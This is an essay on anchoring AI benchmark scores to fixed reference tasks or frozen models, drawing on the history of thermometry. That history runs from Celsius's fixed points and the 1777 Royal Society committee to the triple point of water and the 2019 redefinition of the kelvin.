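# Anchoring AI capability scales to fixed reference tasks, on the model of the thermometer's fixed points

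## What a temperature scale and a capability score both need

Anchoring a scale means tying its numbers to something that does not change. Thermometry uses fixed points, which are states, such as melting ice, that always have the same temperature under stated conditions and to which people have assigned a number. Because thermometer makers agreed on those states, people can compare readings from different laboratories and decades. Testers of artificial intelligence (AI) models have no such agreement. Developers and outside testers publish the percentage of a set of tasks that each model solves, and when the set becomes too easy, they switch to another. Some researchers have therefore begun to look for a task, a model or a group of people that they can hold constant as an anchor, so that the scores keep their meaning.

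Scores on two different tests do not by themselves show how far apart two models are. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports that Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, scored 49.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real open-source software. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 just over two years later. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that it scored 49.1 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, which also consists of programming problems from open-source projects. The difference of a tenth of a percentage point does not measure how much Anthropic's models improved in that time.

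The two percentages count different kinds of success. On SWE-bench Verified, a program grades the model's fix automatically. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares this grading with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. METR, which evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written changes ("PRs", or pull requests) and found that many that passed the automatic grading would not be merged. FrontierCode has a stricter standard. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 required a fix to be good enough to merge, and the grading combined hidden tests with a maintainer's checklist that covered behaviour, style and project conventions.

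Suppose a single scale of coding ability did fit both sets. The difficulty of a set is the level of ability on that scale at which a model would be expected to succeed half the time. Each of the two models succeeded about half the time, so each model's ability is close to the difficulty of its own set. The gap in ability between the models is therefore roughly the gap in difficulty between the sets, which can't be worked out from the two scores.

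### What goes into a score

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adds that a community of researchers typically chooses it as a shared framework. The scoring rule is part of the definition because the same tasks yield different numbers under different rules. When the company Cognition launched the FrontierCode benchmark, it reported both a pass rate and a score on three nested subsets of 50, 100 and 150 tasks, so one model can have six results (*Introducing FrontierCode*).

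A model also needs a harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools and limits within which it attempts a task, and the harness can change its score considerably. On OSWorld, a benchmark of operating a computer through its screen, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9 percent, and 22.0 percent when Anthropic allowed it more steps. The extra steps raised its score by 7.1 points, which equals its original lead over the next-best system, which scored 7.8 percent.

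Fable's 49.1 percent also depends on the harness. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, relays Anthropic's scores of 45.3 percent at High effort and 49.1 percent at Xhigh, where "effort" controls how much the model reasons before it answers. At the top setting, Max, the average cost of a task rose to $44.70 and the score fell below the Xhigh result, according to Franzen. Franzen also gives 41.1 percent for a rival, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, on the same benchmark, but that run was at Medium, so its harness differed from the one behind Fable's 49.1 percent.

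A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. If one model solves 99 of 100 tasks, another could be far better and solve only one more. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, tells testers of the most advanced models to watch for saturation when they choose a benchmark. It also asks them to consider contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the tasks or answers used to test it later. A model trained on the published fix for a software bug may reproduce the fix without being able to find the bug.

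Drift is a change over time in what a score means even though the test keeps the same name, which makes it harder to notice than the change from FrontierCode 1.1 to FrontierCode 2.0. For instance, a company that offers a model over the internet may start to store the model's internal numbers less precisely to save computing power. NAAIMES warns that such changes can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to see in overall results. A tester who repeats last year's test on a model with the same name may then record a decline caused by the way the company now runs the model.

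### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Scales also differ in what their numbers tell a reader. Numbers on an ordinal scale give only an order, like places in a race. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports on a leaderboard for building interactive 3D scenes, where Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 rank first, second and third. Their ratings are 1,271, 1,204 and 1,202, so the gaps are 67 points and 2 points, a difference the ranks don't show. The 2-point gap is also small compared with the uncertainty in the ratings, since the 95 percent confidence interval for Sonnet alone runs from 1,176 to 1,232.

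On an interval scale, equal differences in number represent equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. Its zero is set by convention, so ratios between Celsius temperatures are meaningless. For example, 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C; in Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees. Elo ratings, such as those on the 3D leaderboard, are also meant to have equal intervals. They are calculated from head-to-head comparisons, and a given lead represents the same expected share of wins anywhere on the scale. By the usual formula, a model with a 67-point lead is expected to win about 60 percent of comparisons, and one with a 2-point lead about half. Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave these percentages unchanged, because the zero of the Elo scale is also arbitrary.

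A ratio scale also has a zero that means "none". The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so 300 K is twice 150 K. Working time is another example, since a two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task.

A benchmark percentage is a ratio scale for the number of tasks solved, but as a measure of ability it is at best ordinal until someone shows more. The upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 33.4 to 49.0 percent. The benchmark has 500 tasks, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, so the model went from 167 solved tasks to 245, a gain of 78. We can't infer from the count that solving another 78 would take the same improvement in ability, and those tasks may well be harder, because models tend to solve the easy ones first. A score of zero also doesn't mean zero ability, since a model that solves none of the 500 tasks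 can still have some ability to program.

### The thing measured, the instrument and the reference state

Imagine a sealed glass tube with some liquid in it and no marks. In a warm bath the liquid rises, but its height in millimetres is not yet a temperature. Someone has to put the tube in melting ice and scratch a line where the liquid stops. The thing measured is the temperature of the bath, the instrument is the tube, and melting ice is the reference state that marks the instrument. (The Celsius scale added boiling water, which gives the distance between marks as well as a starting point.)

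Metrologists, who study measurement, call the thing measured the measurand. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* discusses the term's current definition, "quantity intended to be measured", and concludes that analysts must decide what they intend to measure and state it at the start. In AI evaluation, analysts usually intend to measure a capability, such as answering graduate-level science questions. A capability score is a number, inferred from results on tasks, that is meant to express how able a model is.

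It is less clear whose capability the score measures. On benchmarks where a model acts over many steps, Stanford AIMS Lab treats the model and its scaffold (the part of the harness that runs its tools and handles its errors) as one test subject, so the estimated ability belongs partly to the scaffold. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to record what identifies the system, such as its name and version, separately from the conditions in which it ran, such as its tools and budget. Similarly, to interpret a temperature reading, a chemist would want to know whether the thermometer was in the liquid or touching the hot glass.

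The obvious candidate for the instrument is the automated benchmark evaluation, which the US standards institute NIST describes as "a common measurement instrument" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The reference state is what AI evaluation most lacks. The metrology glossary of NPL India, the country's national measurement laboratory, defines a conventional reference scale as one "defined by formal agreement", and AI testers have no such agreement. Carro and colleagues list baselines, which are results used as reference points for a comparison, but evaluators choose these separately for each study. The AI counterpart of melting ice would depend on how one maps the thermometer onto the AI test, which can be done in two ways.

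### The benchmark as thermometer

One way to draw the analogy is to treat the benchmark as the thermometer, the model as the body being measured, and the percentage score as the height of the liquid. Melting ice always has the same temperature, so its counterpart is a model that always has the same capability. This is a frozen model, whose version does not change, so people can test it again later.

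Suppose a frozen model solves 60 percent of an old benchmark, and testers later find that it solves 20 percent of a new one. A score of 20 percent on the new benchmark then corresponds to 60 percent on the old one. If both benchmarks measure the same capability, a later model that solves 45 percent of the new one is more capable than the frozen model, even if nobody runs it on the old tasks. One reference point is not enough to determine how much more capable it is.

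On this view, keeping a set of tasks unchanged allows comparisons over time but does not supply fixed points. An unmarked thermometer tube can likewise show whether today's bath is warmer than yesterday's without being calibrated in ice. The comparisons end when the liquid reaches the top of the tube, or when scores reach the maximum (saturation), and they never extend to another tube or another set of tasks.

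AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, uses a model as its reference. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's summary, an AI judge decides for each instruction whether the tested model wins or loses against GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. A score of 50% therefore means the tested model is level with GPT-4, to the extent that the judge is reliable. The Epoch Capabilities Index also uses models as its fixed points. According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, it combines around 40 benchmarks on one scale.

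A frozen model has to fall within the range of the benchmark it marks. If it solves none of the new tasks, testers learn only that its ability is below the level they require, just as melting ice is useless for marking a thermometer that starts at 500 degrees. Because models are improving quickly, one frozen model cannot stay useful for long, and testers would need a series of them with overlapping ranges.

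### The task as fixed point

The other version of the comparison uses no thermometer. A potter can estimate a kiln's temperature by putting in small pieces of tin, lead and zinc, which melt at about 232, 327 and 420 °C. If the tin and lead melt and the zinc stays solid, the kiln is between 327 and 420 °C. The metals' melting points are the fixed points, and the potter compares the kiln with them directly.

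On a capability scale, the metals are replaced by reference tasks, which testers keep unchanged so that they can tie scores from different dates to one scale. A model's place on the scale depends on the difficulty of the tasks it solves and fails. Tasks are less consistent than metals, because lead always melts at 350 degrees, while a model may solve a task one day and fail it the next. A task's difficulty is therefore the point on the scale where a model has a 50 percent chance of solving it, not a sharp threshold between failure and success. The word "benchmark" also once meant a fixed reference. Eriksson and colleagues recount that a bench mark was a groove that surveyors cut to support a levelling rod and from which they measured heights.

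The benchmark LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems from programming competitions. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that older models were tested on 713 or 880 of its problems and newer ones on all 1,055. Their results are not directly comparable without equating, a statistical adjustment between versions of a test. Where the versions overlap, the shared problems can be used to make that adjustment, serving as fixed points like the metals in the kiln. No frozen model is needed, provided the shared problems are as hard for the new models as they were for the old.

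### What has to stay constant

Evaluators use both versions of the comparison, often without saying which. The choice determines what they must preserve and what they can replace.

| | Thermometry | Benchmark as thermometer | Task as fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing measured | Temperature of a bath | Capability of a model | Capability of a model |
| Instrument | Tube of liquid | Benchmark and harness | Harness and grading, which show whether the model succeeded |
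| Reference state | Melting ice | Frozen model | Reference task |
| Must stay constant | Purity of the ice, air pressure | The frozen model and the way its provider runs it | The task, its grading and its difficulty |
| Free to change | The tube | The tasks | The models |

Testers who rely on frozen models need lasting access to them and need to know that the model behind a given name hasn't changed. The NAAIMES guide recommends that testers record the model version, the provider, the exact code and all settings, and that they investigate results that differ greatly from published ones. Reference tasks are easier to store, since a task is a file. The harness is a problem in both cases. The guide requires identical scoring for every model but lets the prompts and settings depend on the purpose of the test, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could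 do.

A task's difficulty depends on what the models have seen, however, so a leaked task becomes easier for every model that trains on it, even though its text stays the same. Retesting a frozen model does not reveal this, because its training ended before the leak and its score stays the same. The benchmark therefore seems to be in order even though it has begun to give newer models scores that are too high. An ice bath would reveal the corresponding fault in a thermometer, because a thermometer whose marks have slipped reads wrong in ice as well as at other temperatures.

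## How melting ice and boiling water became fixed points

### Cellars, butter and body heat

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that workmen marked thermometers by their own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, quotes his complaint. It also lists the reference points that people tried between about 1600 and 1771, including a candle flame, the first night frost, the greatest heat of summer, melting butter, and the hottest water in which a person could hold a hand still.

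Most of these have obvious faults. The melting point of butter depends on its composition, and nobody can produce the first night frost on demand. Body heat was easier to obtain, and the instrument maker Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit used it for his weather thermometers. Burckhardt quotes the method in his 1871 history, *Die wichtigsten Thermometer des achtzehnten Jahrhunderts*. Fahrenheit put 0 at the temperature of a mixture of ice, water and salt, and 32 at that of ice and water. For the third point, 96, he held the thermometer in the mouth or armpit of a healthy person. But healthy people differ in temperature by a degree or so on his scale, and the same person is usually warmer in the evening than in the early morning.

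The cellars of the Paris Observatory were a more serious candidate, because their temperature hardly changed between summer and winter. Philippe de La Hire, who recorded the yearly extremes of heat and cold in Paris from 1670, noted that his thermometer stood at 48 in the cellars. His readings are comparable with one another because he kept to one instrument, but they were harder to compare with anyone else's. By the time the mathematician Johann Heinrich Lambert tried, the thermometer had long since broken, and he had to reconstruct its scale from a few observations of uneven quality.

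Around 1740 Jacques-Barthélemy Micheli du Crest, from Geneva, chose the temperature of the Paris Observatory's cellars and that of boiling water as his two fixed points. He believed that the earth had the same temperature everywhere at sufficient depth, and thought he had found that temperature again 447 feet below ground between Calais and Boulogne. The physicist Jean-Antoine Nollet objected that ice is easier to find than a deep cellar, and that even the Observatory's cellar was not perfectly constant. Du Crest was wrong about the earth, because its temperature at a given depth differs from place to place.

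Water was also already in use, with mixed results. René-Antoine de Réaumur's thermometers contained alcohol and were marked 80 at what he took to be the boiling point of water. Du Crest found that water would actually boil at 110 or even above 115 on them. According to Burckhardt, Réaumur had marked the boiling point of the alcohol in the tube, which is lower than that of water.

### What Celsius tested in 1742

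Anders Celsius, professor of astronomy at Uppsala, had been comparing thermometers since 1722 and trusted none of them, according to Uppsala University's *Anders Celsius*. It was not obvious that water froze and boiled at the same temperature everywhere, as the university's *History of the Celsius temperature scale* points out. Celsius's 1742 paper on "two persistent degrees on a thermometer" describes how he tested this.

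For the lower point he used wet snow, since he held that water begins to freeze at the temperature at which snow melts. The mercury stood at the same height whatever the barometer showed. Snow in a heated stove melted at that temperature too, and so did snow at other latitudes. (Pressure does affect the melting point, but ordinary changes in the weather shift it by less than a thousandth of a degree, which Celsius could not have seen.)

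For the upper point, Celsius boiled water in a teapot, put the thermometer in, and had someone work a bellows on the coals until the water boiled violently again. He left the thermometer in for six to eight minutes before noting the mercury's height. Fahrenheit had already discovered that this height changed with the barometer. Celsius confirmed the effect and stated the rule that a one-inch change in the barometer moved the mercury 8 divisions on his thermometer. As the standard for marking the boiling point he chose 25 inches and 3 lines, which he took to be the average pressure in Sweden. If the barometer stood half an inch below that, a maker following the rule would put the boiling mark 4 divisions above the observed height. *Anders Celsius and the fixed points of the Celsius scale* (1997) credits his measurement of the effect with "a very high degree of accuracy".

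Celsius divided the distance between the marks into 100 parts, with 0 at boiling and 100 at melting. He had used a thermometer by the French astronomer Joseph-Nicolas Delisle that also had its zero at boiling, which avoided negative numbers in winter. Others reversed the scale soon after his death in 1744. Lindroth (2008), in *Anders Celsius*, dates the change at the Uppsala observatory to 1747. The reversal did not change the fixed points, because a reading on one version is 100 minus the reading on the other.

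In Lyon, Jean-Pierre Christin published his own hundred-degree mercury thermometer in 1743, independently of Celsius. Burckhardt ranks it below Celsius's because Christin ignored the barometer when he marked the boiling point. Celsius stated the pressure at which the water had to boil.

### Reading a temperature from two marks

Once a thermometer has its two marks, a formula gives every other temperature. Let x0 be the height of the mercury in melting ice, x100 its height in boiling water at standard pressure, and x its height in whatever one is measuring. With the modern numbering, the temperature is

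t = 100(x − x0)/(x100 − x0).

If the mercury in a thermometer stands at 40 mm in melting ice, 240 mm in boiling water and 90 mm in a bath, the bath is at 100 × (90 − 40)/(240 − 40) = 25 degrees, or 75 on Celsius's original scale, which ran in the opposite direction. The formula assigns equal numbers of degrees to equal lengths. That spacing is a choice the fixed points don't determine, since thermometers filled with different liquids can agree at both points and disagree between them.

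Suppose the maker of this thermometer set the boiling mark on a day of low pressure, when water boiled at 99 degrees, and made no correction. The mark is then at 238 mm, one degree too low. At a true temperature of 50 degrees the mercury stands at 140 mm, and the formula with the wrong mark gives 100 × 100/198, or about 50.5. At a true 200 degrees it stands at 440 mm, and the formula gives about 202. The error is about half a degree at 50, one degree at 100 and two degrees at 200, so it grows in proportion to the distance from the melting point.

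If a thermometer's two marks are misplaced, a reading between them is off by no more than the larger of the two errors, apart from a small rounding in the arithmetic. The error can keep growing as readings move beyond the marks. The same is true of any scale fixed at two points and extended in a straight line. If testers anchored a capability scale to two old AI models, a mistake in placing either one would matter most for the newest models, which lie far above both.

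### The Royal Society's committee

In 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed a committee of seven men to recommend how makers should set the fixed points. The committee's two leading members were the chemist Henry Cavendish and Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan who had studied boiling for years. *The Report of the Committee Appointed by the Royal Society to Consider…* (Heberden, Planta and colleagues, 1777) starts from the values everybody already accepted, 32 °F for melting ice and 212 °F for boiling water. Yet the boiling mark stood two or three degrees higher on some thermometers than on others, even among those by the best makers. When the committee put a number of them in steam at the same pressure, the highest and lowest readings differed by 3¼ °F.

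One cause was air pressure, since nobody had settled what the barometer should read when a maker marked the boiling point. A rise in the barometer from 29½ to 30½ inches raised the boiling point by 1.59 °F, according to De Luc's rule.

The other cause was that some makers heated the whole column of mercury and others heated little more than the bulb. The committee considered a thermometer dipped in boiling water only up to the freezing mark, leaving 180 degrees of the column in air at 112 °F. Immersing the whole thermometer would heat the exposed mercury by 100 degrees. Mercury expands by about 1/11,500 of its volume for each degree, so the column would lengthen by 180 × 100/11,500, or a little over 1½ degrees. Two careful makers using the same pot of water could therefore differ by that much on where to mark the boiling point.

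The committee therefore told makers to heat the whole column, and set a standard pressure of 29.8 inches, about 757 mm. A table gave the correction for other pressures, so makers did not have to wait for the right weather. If the barometer stood at 29 inches, the 212 mark had to go above the observed point by 7 thousandths of the distance between the freezing and boiling marks.

The committee chose 29.8 inches partly for convenience. A standard of 29.4 would have agreed best with the average of the thermometers it tested, but those differed so widely that it saw little value in matching their average. It preferred a pressure that would more often let makers work without a correction. It settled on 29.8 because the new boiling point would then lie exactly three-quarters of a degree above De Luc's on his own scale, which made conversion easy. Any of these pressures would have worked as long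 as all makers used the same one.

### Steam in place of water

The committee chiefly recommended keeping the thermometer out of the water and exposing it only to the steam. It described a covered metal pot with a chimney and a loose tin plate on top, which kept air out but lifted before pressure built up. The thermometer passed through the cover so that the boiling mark showed just above the cover.

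The case for steam was that it gave steadier readings. In boiling water, the same thermometer's readings on the same day could vary by up to half a degree, depending on how the committee ran the trial. The reading rose about 0.06 °F for each extra inch of water above the bulb, and heating the sides of the pot as well as the bottom sometimes changed it. In steam, the speed of boiling made a difference of at most a tenth of a degree, and usually none that the committee could detect. The depth of the water didn't matter. But if the cover fitted loosely, removing the tin plate made the reading fall by several degrees.

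The committee also allowed makers to keep using water. Thermometers read 0.48 °F higher on average with the bulb slightly under water than in steam, so the committee set a lower pressure, 29½ inches, for makers who immersed the bulb this way in a closed pot. This is 0.3 inches below the pressure for steam, which offsets the 0.48 °F, so both methods put the mark in the same place.

Even in steam, and after correction for pressure, readings still varied from day to day, usually by no more than a quarter of a degree. With one thermometer, three of eighteen readings differed by more, and one of them was 0.65 °F away from some of the others. "We do not at all know what this difference could be owing to", Heberden and colleagues wrote. Differences in the water could not fully explain it, because they would have affected every thermometer equally, and the gaps between the thermometers also changed.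 The committee published its rules anyway. An unexplained quarter of a degree was tolerable when makers had been disagreeing by two or three degrees, and it mattered even less for weather readings. The committee estimated that an error of 1½ °F at the boiling mark shrinks to a quarter of a degree at 62 °F.

Its members also did not agree on why steam should be steadier. De Luc wrote to Cavendish that steam and water mix in the pot and ought to influence each other's temperature. Cavendish replied that water touching a bubble cools as it turns to steam, which holds the bubble at the boiling point, but he could not calculate whether the cooling was fast enough. According to the University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?*, De Luc accepted the method because of the trial results, while the theory remained unsettled.

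### Water hotter than its boiling point

De Luc had good reason to be wary of using boiling water as a fixed point. In *The Myth of the Boiling Point*, Chang (2007) recounts how De Luc removed dissolved air from water by shaking it in a sealed flask for four weeks. The water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled explosively. Heating water above its normal boiling point without it boiling is called superheating, and nineteenth-century researchers competed to push it further. Georg Krebs reached an estimated 200 °C in 1869.

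More ordinary conditions, such as the vessel's material, also affect the temperature at which water boils. In the 1810s Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 100 °C in a metal vessel and at 101.2 °C in a glass one. Chang doubted these reports, so he repeated the experiments in 2004 and 2007. He easily found differences of 3 °C between vessels, with the lowest temperatures in metal and the highest in some ceramics. Water without dissolved air reached 108 or 109 °C before it exploded.

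People were able to calibrate thermometers with boiling water even though its temperature can vary by several degrees. The University of Cambridge's *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?* partly explains this by noting that the most extreme temperatures occur before boiling starts, and the water cools once it boils steadily. People also ordinarily boiled water that still contained air, in vessels that were slightly rough or dirty, and both of these conditions prevent superheating. The committee used metal pots, which avoided the problem with glass. Measuring the temperature of the steam instead of the water removed much of the remaining variation. In 1842 François Marcet found that when water in a glass vessel was above 105 °C, the steam leaving it was only a few tenths of a degree above 100 °C.

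### How anyone could know that a point was fixed

Checking whether water always boils at the same temperature requires a reliable thermometer, but making one requires something that always has the same temperature. This circularity is the main subject of the first chapter of Chang's book.

Chang answers that people didn't need a trustworthy thermometer to begin with. They started with touch, which is good enough to show that the liquid in a tube rises when things get clearly warmer. That gave them a reason to trust the tube, which they could then use to correct their sense of touch. Someone who moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold into a lukewarm bowl feels two different temperatures, but the liquid in the tube stands at the same height throughout the bowl. According to NYU, Chang requires only that a new standard agree well enough with the old one, and the new standard may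 take precedence over the old one in particular cases. He calls this process "epistemic iteration", in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before and can correct it.

A thermoscope, a liquid-filled tube without numbers, is enough for a first test of a fixed point. An experimenter puts it in melting snow, scratches a line at the top of the liquid, and puts it in melting snow again a month later. If the liquid returns to the line, either the snow had the same temperature both times or changes in the snow and the tube happened to cancel out. The same result with a second tube, made differently, makes such a coincidence less plausible. The test doesn't require knowing the temperature.

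Once two points have passed testing, a maker can use them to number a thermometer, which can then reveal smaller faults in the points themselves. De Luc could therefore reasonably measure superheated water with a thermometer marked in boiling water. If the boiling mark was one degree out, the thermometer's measurement of any rise was off by about one percent. On a rise of 12 degrees above normal boiling, that is an error of 0.12 degrees, far too small to hide superheating or create the appearance of it. A roughly marked thermometer can also show that the boiling point changes with air pressure, and its maker can use that result to mark the next one more accurately.

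The method can fail, because a test can only expose a variation that somebody thinks to look for. Du Crest compared his cellar with other deep places, found agreement, and concluded too much from it. The committee likewise missed that its steam point depended on dust in the air. Around 1880 the Scottish meteorologist John Aitken showed that steam in dust-free air can cool below its normal condensing temperature without turning back into water. Nobody had noticed because ordinary air contains plenty of dust and nobody had filtered the air in the boiling apparatus.

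The temperature of boiling water turned out to vary with the conditions. The temperature of steam in a closed metal pot, at 29.8 inches of mercury and with the whole thermometer column heated, was steady to about a quarter of a degree Fahrenheit in most trials. The committee made the point fixed by specifying these conditions, and its specification worked even though it left out dust. Physicists later stopped using the boiling point and based the scale on the triple point of water, where ice, liquid and vapour exist together.

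## From two points to the triple point, and then to a constant

### Ice, air and a sealed cell

Boiling water was the more troublesome of Celsius's two points, but physicists also complained about melting ice. The "ice point" is the temperature at which ice and air-saturated water are in equilibrium at standard atmospheric pressure. Dissolved gases lower the freezing point of water. Michels and Coeterier (1927), in *The ice-point of the Thermometer scale*, put the effect of nitrogen and oxygen from the air at 0.0025 degrees, and warned that carbon dioxide and the products of burning coal gas would add to it. Crushing the ice can add other impurities. Brickwedde (1954), in *Giauque-Kelvin Proposal*, pointed out that it is also hard to keep the water around the ice saturated with air, because melting ice releases pure water that separates it from the air-saturated water. Stimson (1961), in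 *International Practical Temperature Scale of 1948*, considered it difficult to obtain the ice point directly to better than 0.001 degrees.

Ice and liquid water can coexist at many temperatures, one for each pressure. Ice, liquid water and vapour can all coexist only at the triple point, which has a single temperature and a single pressure, about 0.6 percent of an atmosphere. An experimenter who sees all three together therefore doesn't need to measure the pressure, whereas the committee of 1777 had to specify one for its steam. Removing the atmosphere raises the melting temperature by a little over 0.007 degrees, and removing the dissolved air adds another 0.0025, which puts the triple point 0.01 degrees above the ice point.

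The usual apparatus is a sealed glass cell containing only very pure water, with a well down the middle for the thermometer. As Stimson describes it, the operator cools the well from inside until a thick mantle of ice forms around it, then warms the well just enough to melt the innermost ice, leaving a fresh boundary between ice and water close to the thermometer. Over the next one to three days, the temperature rises by 0.0001 to 0.0005 degrees. After that, a cell in an ice bath can stay constant within about 0.0001 degrees for several months. Cells from different sources differed by no more than 0.0002 degrees.

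Michels and Coeterier had tested an early version by measuring the electrical resistance of a platinum wire, which changes with temperature. Four readings on different days lay between 16.28836 and 16.28839 ohms. They then opened the vessel, refilled it with fresh water and got 16.28839 and 16.28838. The agreement corresponds to 0.00023 degrees, the limit of what their electrical equipment could resolve. A third filling, which did not freeze smoothly, differed by about 0.0007 degrees, and they suspected an impurity. They still proposed replacing the ice point with the triple point.

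### Why one point is enough

A Celsius thermometer needs two marks because its formula has two unknowns, the height of the liquid at zero and the length of a degree. A scale that starts at absolute zero has only the second unknown, because physics fixes the zero. Similarly, a unit of weight needs only one standard stone, because everyone knows what zero weight is. The chemist William Giauque began *A Proposal to Redefine the Thermodynamic Temperature Scale* (1939) with a parable about an early scientist who chose two stones anyway, a smooth, hard one and a heavier one of lower quality. A unit defined by the difference between their weights would be no steadier than the worse stone.

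A constant-volume gas thermometer shows how this works for temperature. It is a rigid bulb of gas with a pressure gauge, and for an ideal gas the pressure is proportional to the absolute temperature. The experimenter measures the pressure p_tp with the bulb at the triple point of water, then the pressure p with the bulb in whatever is being measured. If the triple point has the number 273.16 K, the other temperature is

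T = 273.16 K × (p/p_tp), in the limit of low pressure.

Suppose the bulb is in the steam above boiling water and the ratio of pressures is 1.366. Then T = 273.16 × 1.366 = 373.14 K. Subtracting 273.15 converts this to 99.99 °C. The method requires a very exact ratio, because an error of 0.0001 changes the result by 0.027 degrees.

The low-pressure limit is needed because real gases are not ideal. In *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion* (1854), James Joule and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that a thermometer with air at its ordinary density would read 0.4 degrees low at 300 degrees above freezing, and that the error would be proportional to the density. An experimenter can therefore repeat the measurement with less and less gas and extend the trend to zero pressure. If the ratio for boiling water is 1.3668 when the gas is at 80 kilopascals at the triple point, and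 1.3664 when it is at 40, the trend leads to 1.3660 at zero pressure. Different gases give different ratios at 80 kilopascals but should lead to the same limit.

### A proposal that waited a hundred years

Joule and Thomson's paper also proposes using a single point. Thomson had found a way to define absolute temperature through the heat that an ideal engine takes in and gives out, which does not depend on any particular substance. The size of the degree still had to be set, either by assigning a number to one temperature, such as that of melting ice, or by assigning a number, such as 100, to the interval between two temperatures. Joule and Thomson called the one-point method "far preferable in the abstract" and wrote that it "must be adopted ultimately". They kept the two points for the time being because people needed a connection with the thermometers they already had.

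Their method for making the change was to measure the absolute temperature of melting ice in the existing degrees and, once it was known to a tenth of a degree or so, declare that value exact. The interval between melting ice and boiling water would then have to be measured, and might turn out to be slightly more or less than 100 degrees.

Their own best value for melting ice was about 273.7, uncertain by two or three tenths. If they had declared it exact in 1854, boiling water would now be about 100.2 degrees above melting ice, and many thermometers could show the difference. Waiting for better measurements made the change much less noticeable.

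Brickwedde, who chaired an American committee on the temperature scale, wrote that people forgot the proposal until Giauque made it again in 1939. In 1948 the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM), at which member states decide on units, approved the one-point principle without choosing a number. Brickwedde's committee wanted 273.170 for the triple point, the average of recent determinations in several countries, but CGPM's *Definition of the thermodynamic temperature scale* (1954) makes the triple point of water the fundamental fixed point at exactly 273.16 degrees Kelvin.

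The choice between those two numbers made little practical difference, because it changes the interval between melting ice and boiling water by less than 0.004 degrees. Neither number could be false, since it only sets the size of the degree, but both were a little too low to keep the old degree. On present measurements, the triple point would have to be set at about 273.20 to keep water boiling at exactly 100 °C.

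### What happened to boiling water

After 1954 the thermodynamic temperature of boiling water had to be measured, so it had an uncertainty. Stimson converts gas-thermometer results that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 1939 to the new definition and gets 99.994 °C. The two thermometers in that work differed by 0.005 degrees, so the result was still nearly consistent with 100 °C.

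Guildner and Edsinger (1976) found a larger gap in *Deviation of International Practical Temperatures from Thermodynamic Temperatures in the Temperature Range*. Their gas thermometer at the US National Bureau of Standards put boiling water 0.0252 degrees below its assigned 100 °C, with an uncertainty of about 0.002. Older instruments had missed this partly because of sorption, the sticking of gas to the walls of the bulb, which *Spectroradiometric Determination of the Freezing Temperature of Gold* describes as a source of systematic error. Gas that sticks to a cold wall comes off when the wall warms up, which raises the pressure and makes the hot bath seem hotter than it is. Repeating the measurement with a similar bulb would not have exposed the error. *NBS/NIST Gas Thermometry From 0 to 660 °C* reports that other laboratories later got similar results below 140 °C by measuring thermal radiation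 and the speed of sound.

The best current estimate is between the two, at 99.984 °C. The International Temperature Scale of 1990, the practical scale that laboratories use today, puts the boiling point of water slightly lower, at 99.974 °C.

### Which water, and then no water

The triple point depends less on its surroundings than the ice point does, but it still depends on the water. Some water molecules contain heavier forms (isotopes) of hydrogen or oxygen, and their proportion varies from place to place. Stimson notes that rivers rising in the lee of mountain ranges may contain less deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, than normal, and that the surface water of large lakes may contain more. The natural variation he reports would move the triple point by about 0.00006 degrees, and in 1961 he thought such effects were small enough to neglect.

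By 2005 they no longer were. The CIPM's *Clarification of the definition of the kelvin, unit of thermodynamic temperature* (2005) names isotopes as one of the major sources of the remaining variability between triple-point cells. The CIPM, the committee that prepares the conference's decisions, therefore specified that the water should have the composition of a reference material called Vienna Standard Mean Ocean Water, including 0.00015576 moles of deuterium per mole of ordinary hydrogen. The number 273.16 stayed the same.

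Since 20 May 2019 the kelvin has been defined by fixing the Boltzmann constant k, which relates temperature to energy, at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The definition no longer mentions water. One kelvin is the change in temperature that changes the thermal energy kT by 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules. BIPM's *kelvin*, a short history from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, gives two reasons for the change: the old definition required pure water of a well-defined isotopic composition, and new methods of measuring temperature had to start from it.

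In a gas such as argon, u² = 5kT/3m, where u is the speed of sound and m is the average mass of a molecule. At the triple point of water, sound travels through argon at about 308 metres per second. Before 2019, T was exact by definition there, so an experimenter measured u and m and calculated k. The same experiment now uses the exact value of k to calculate T.

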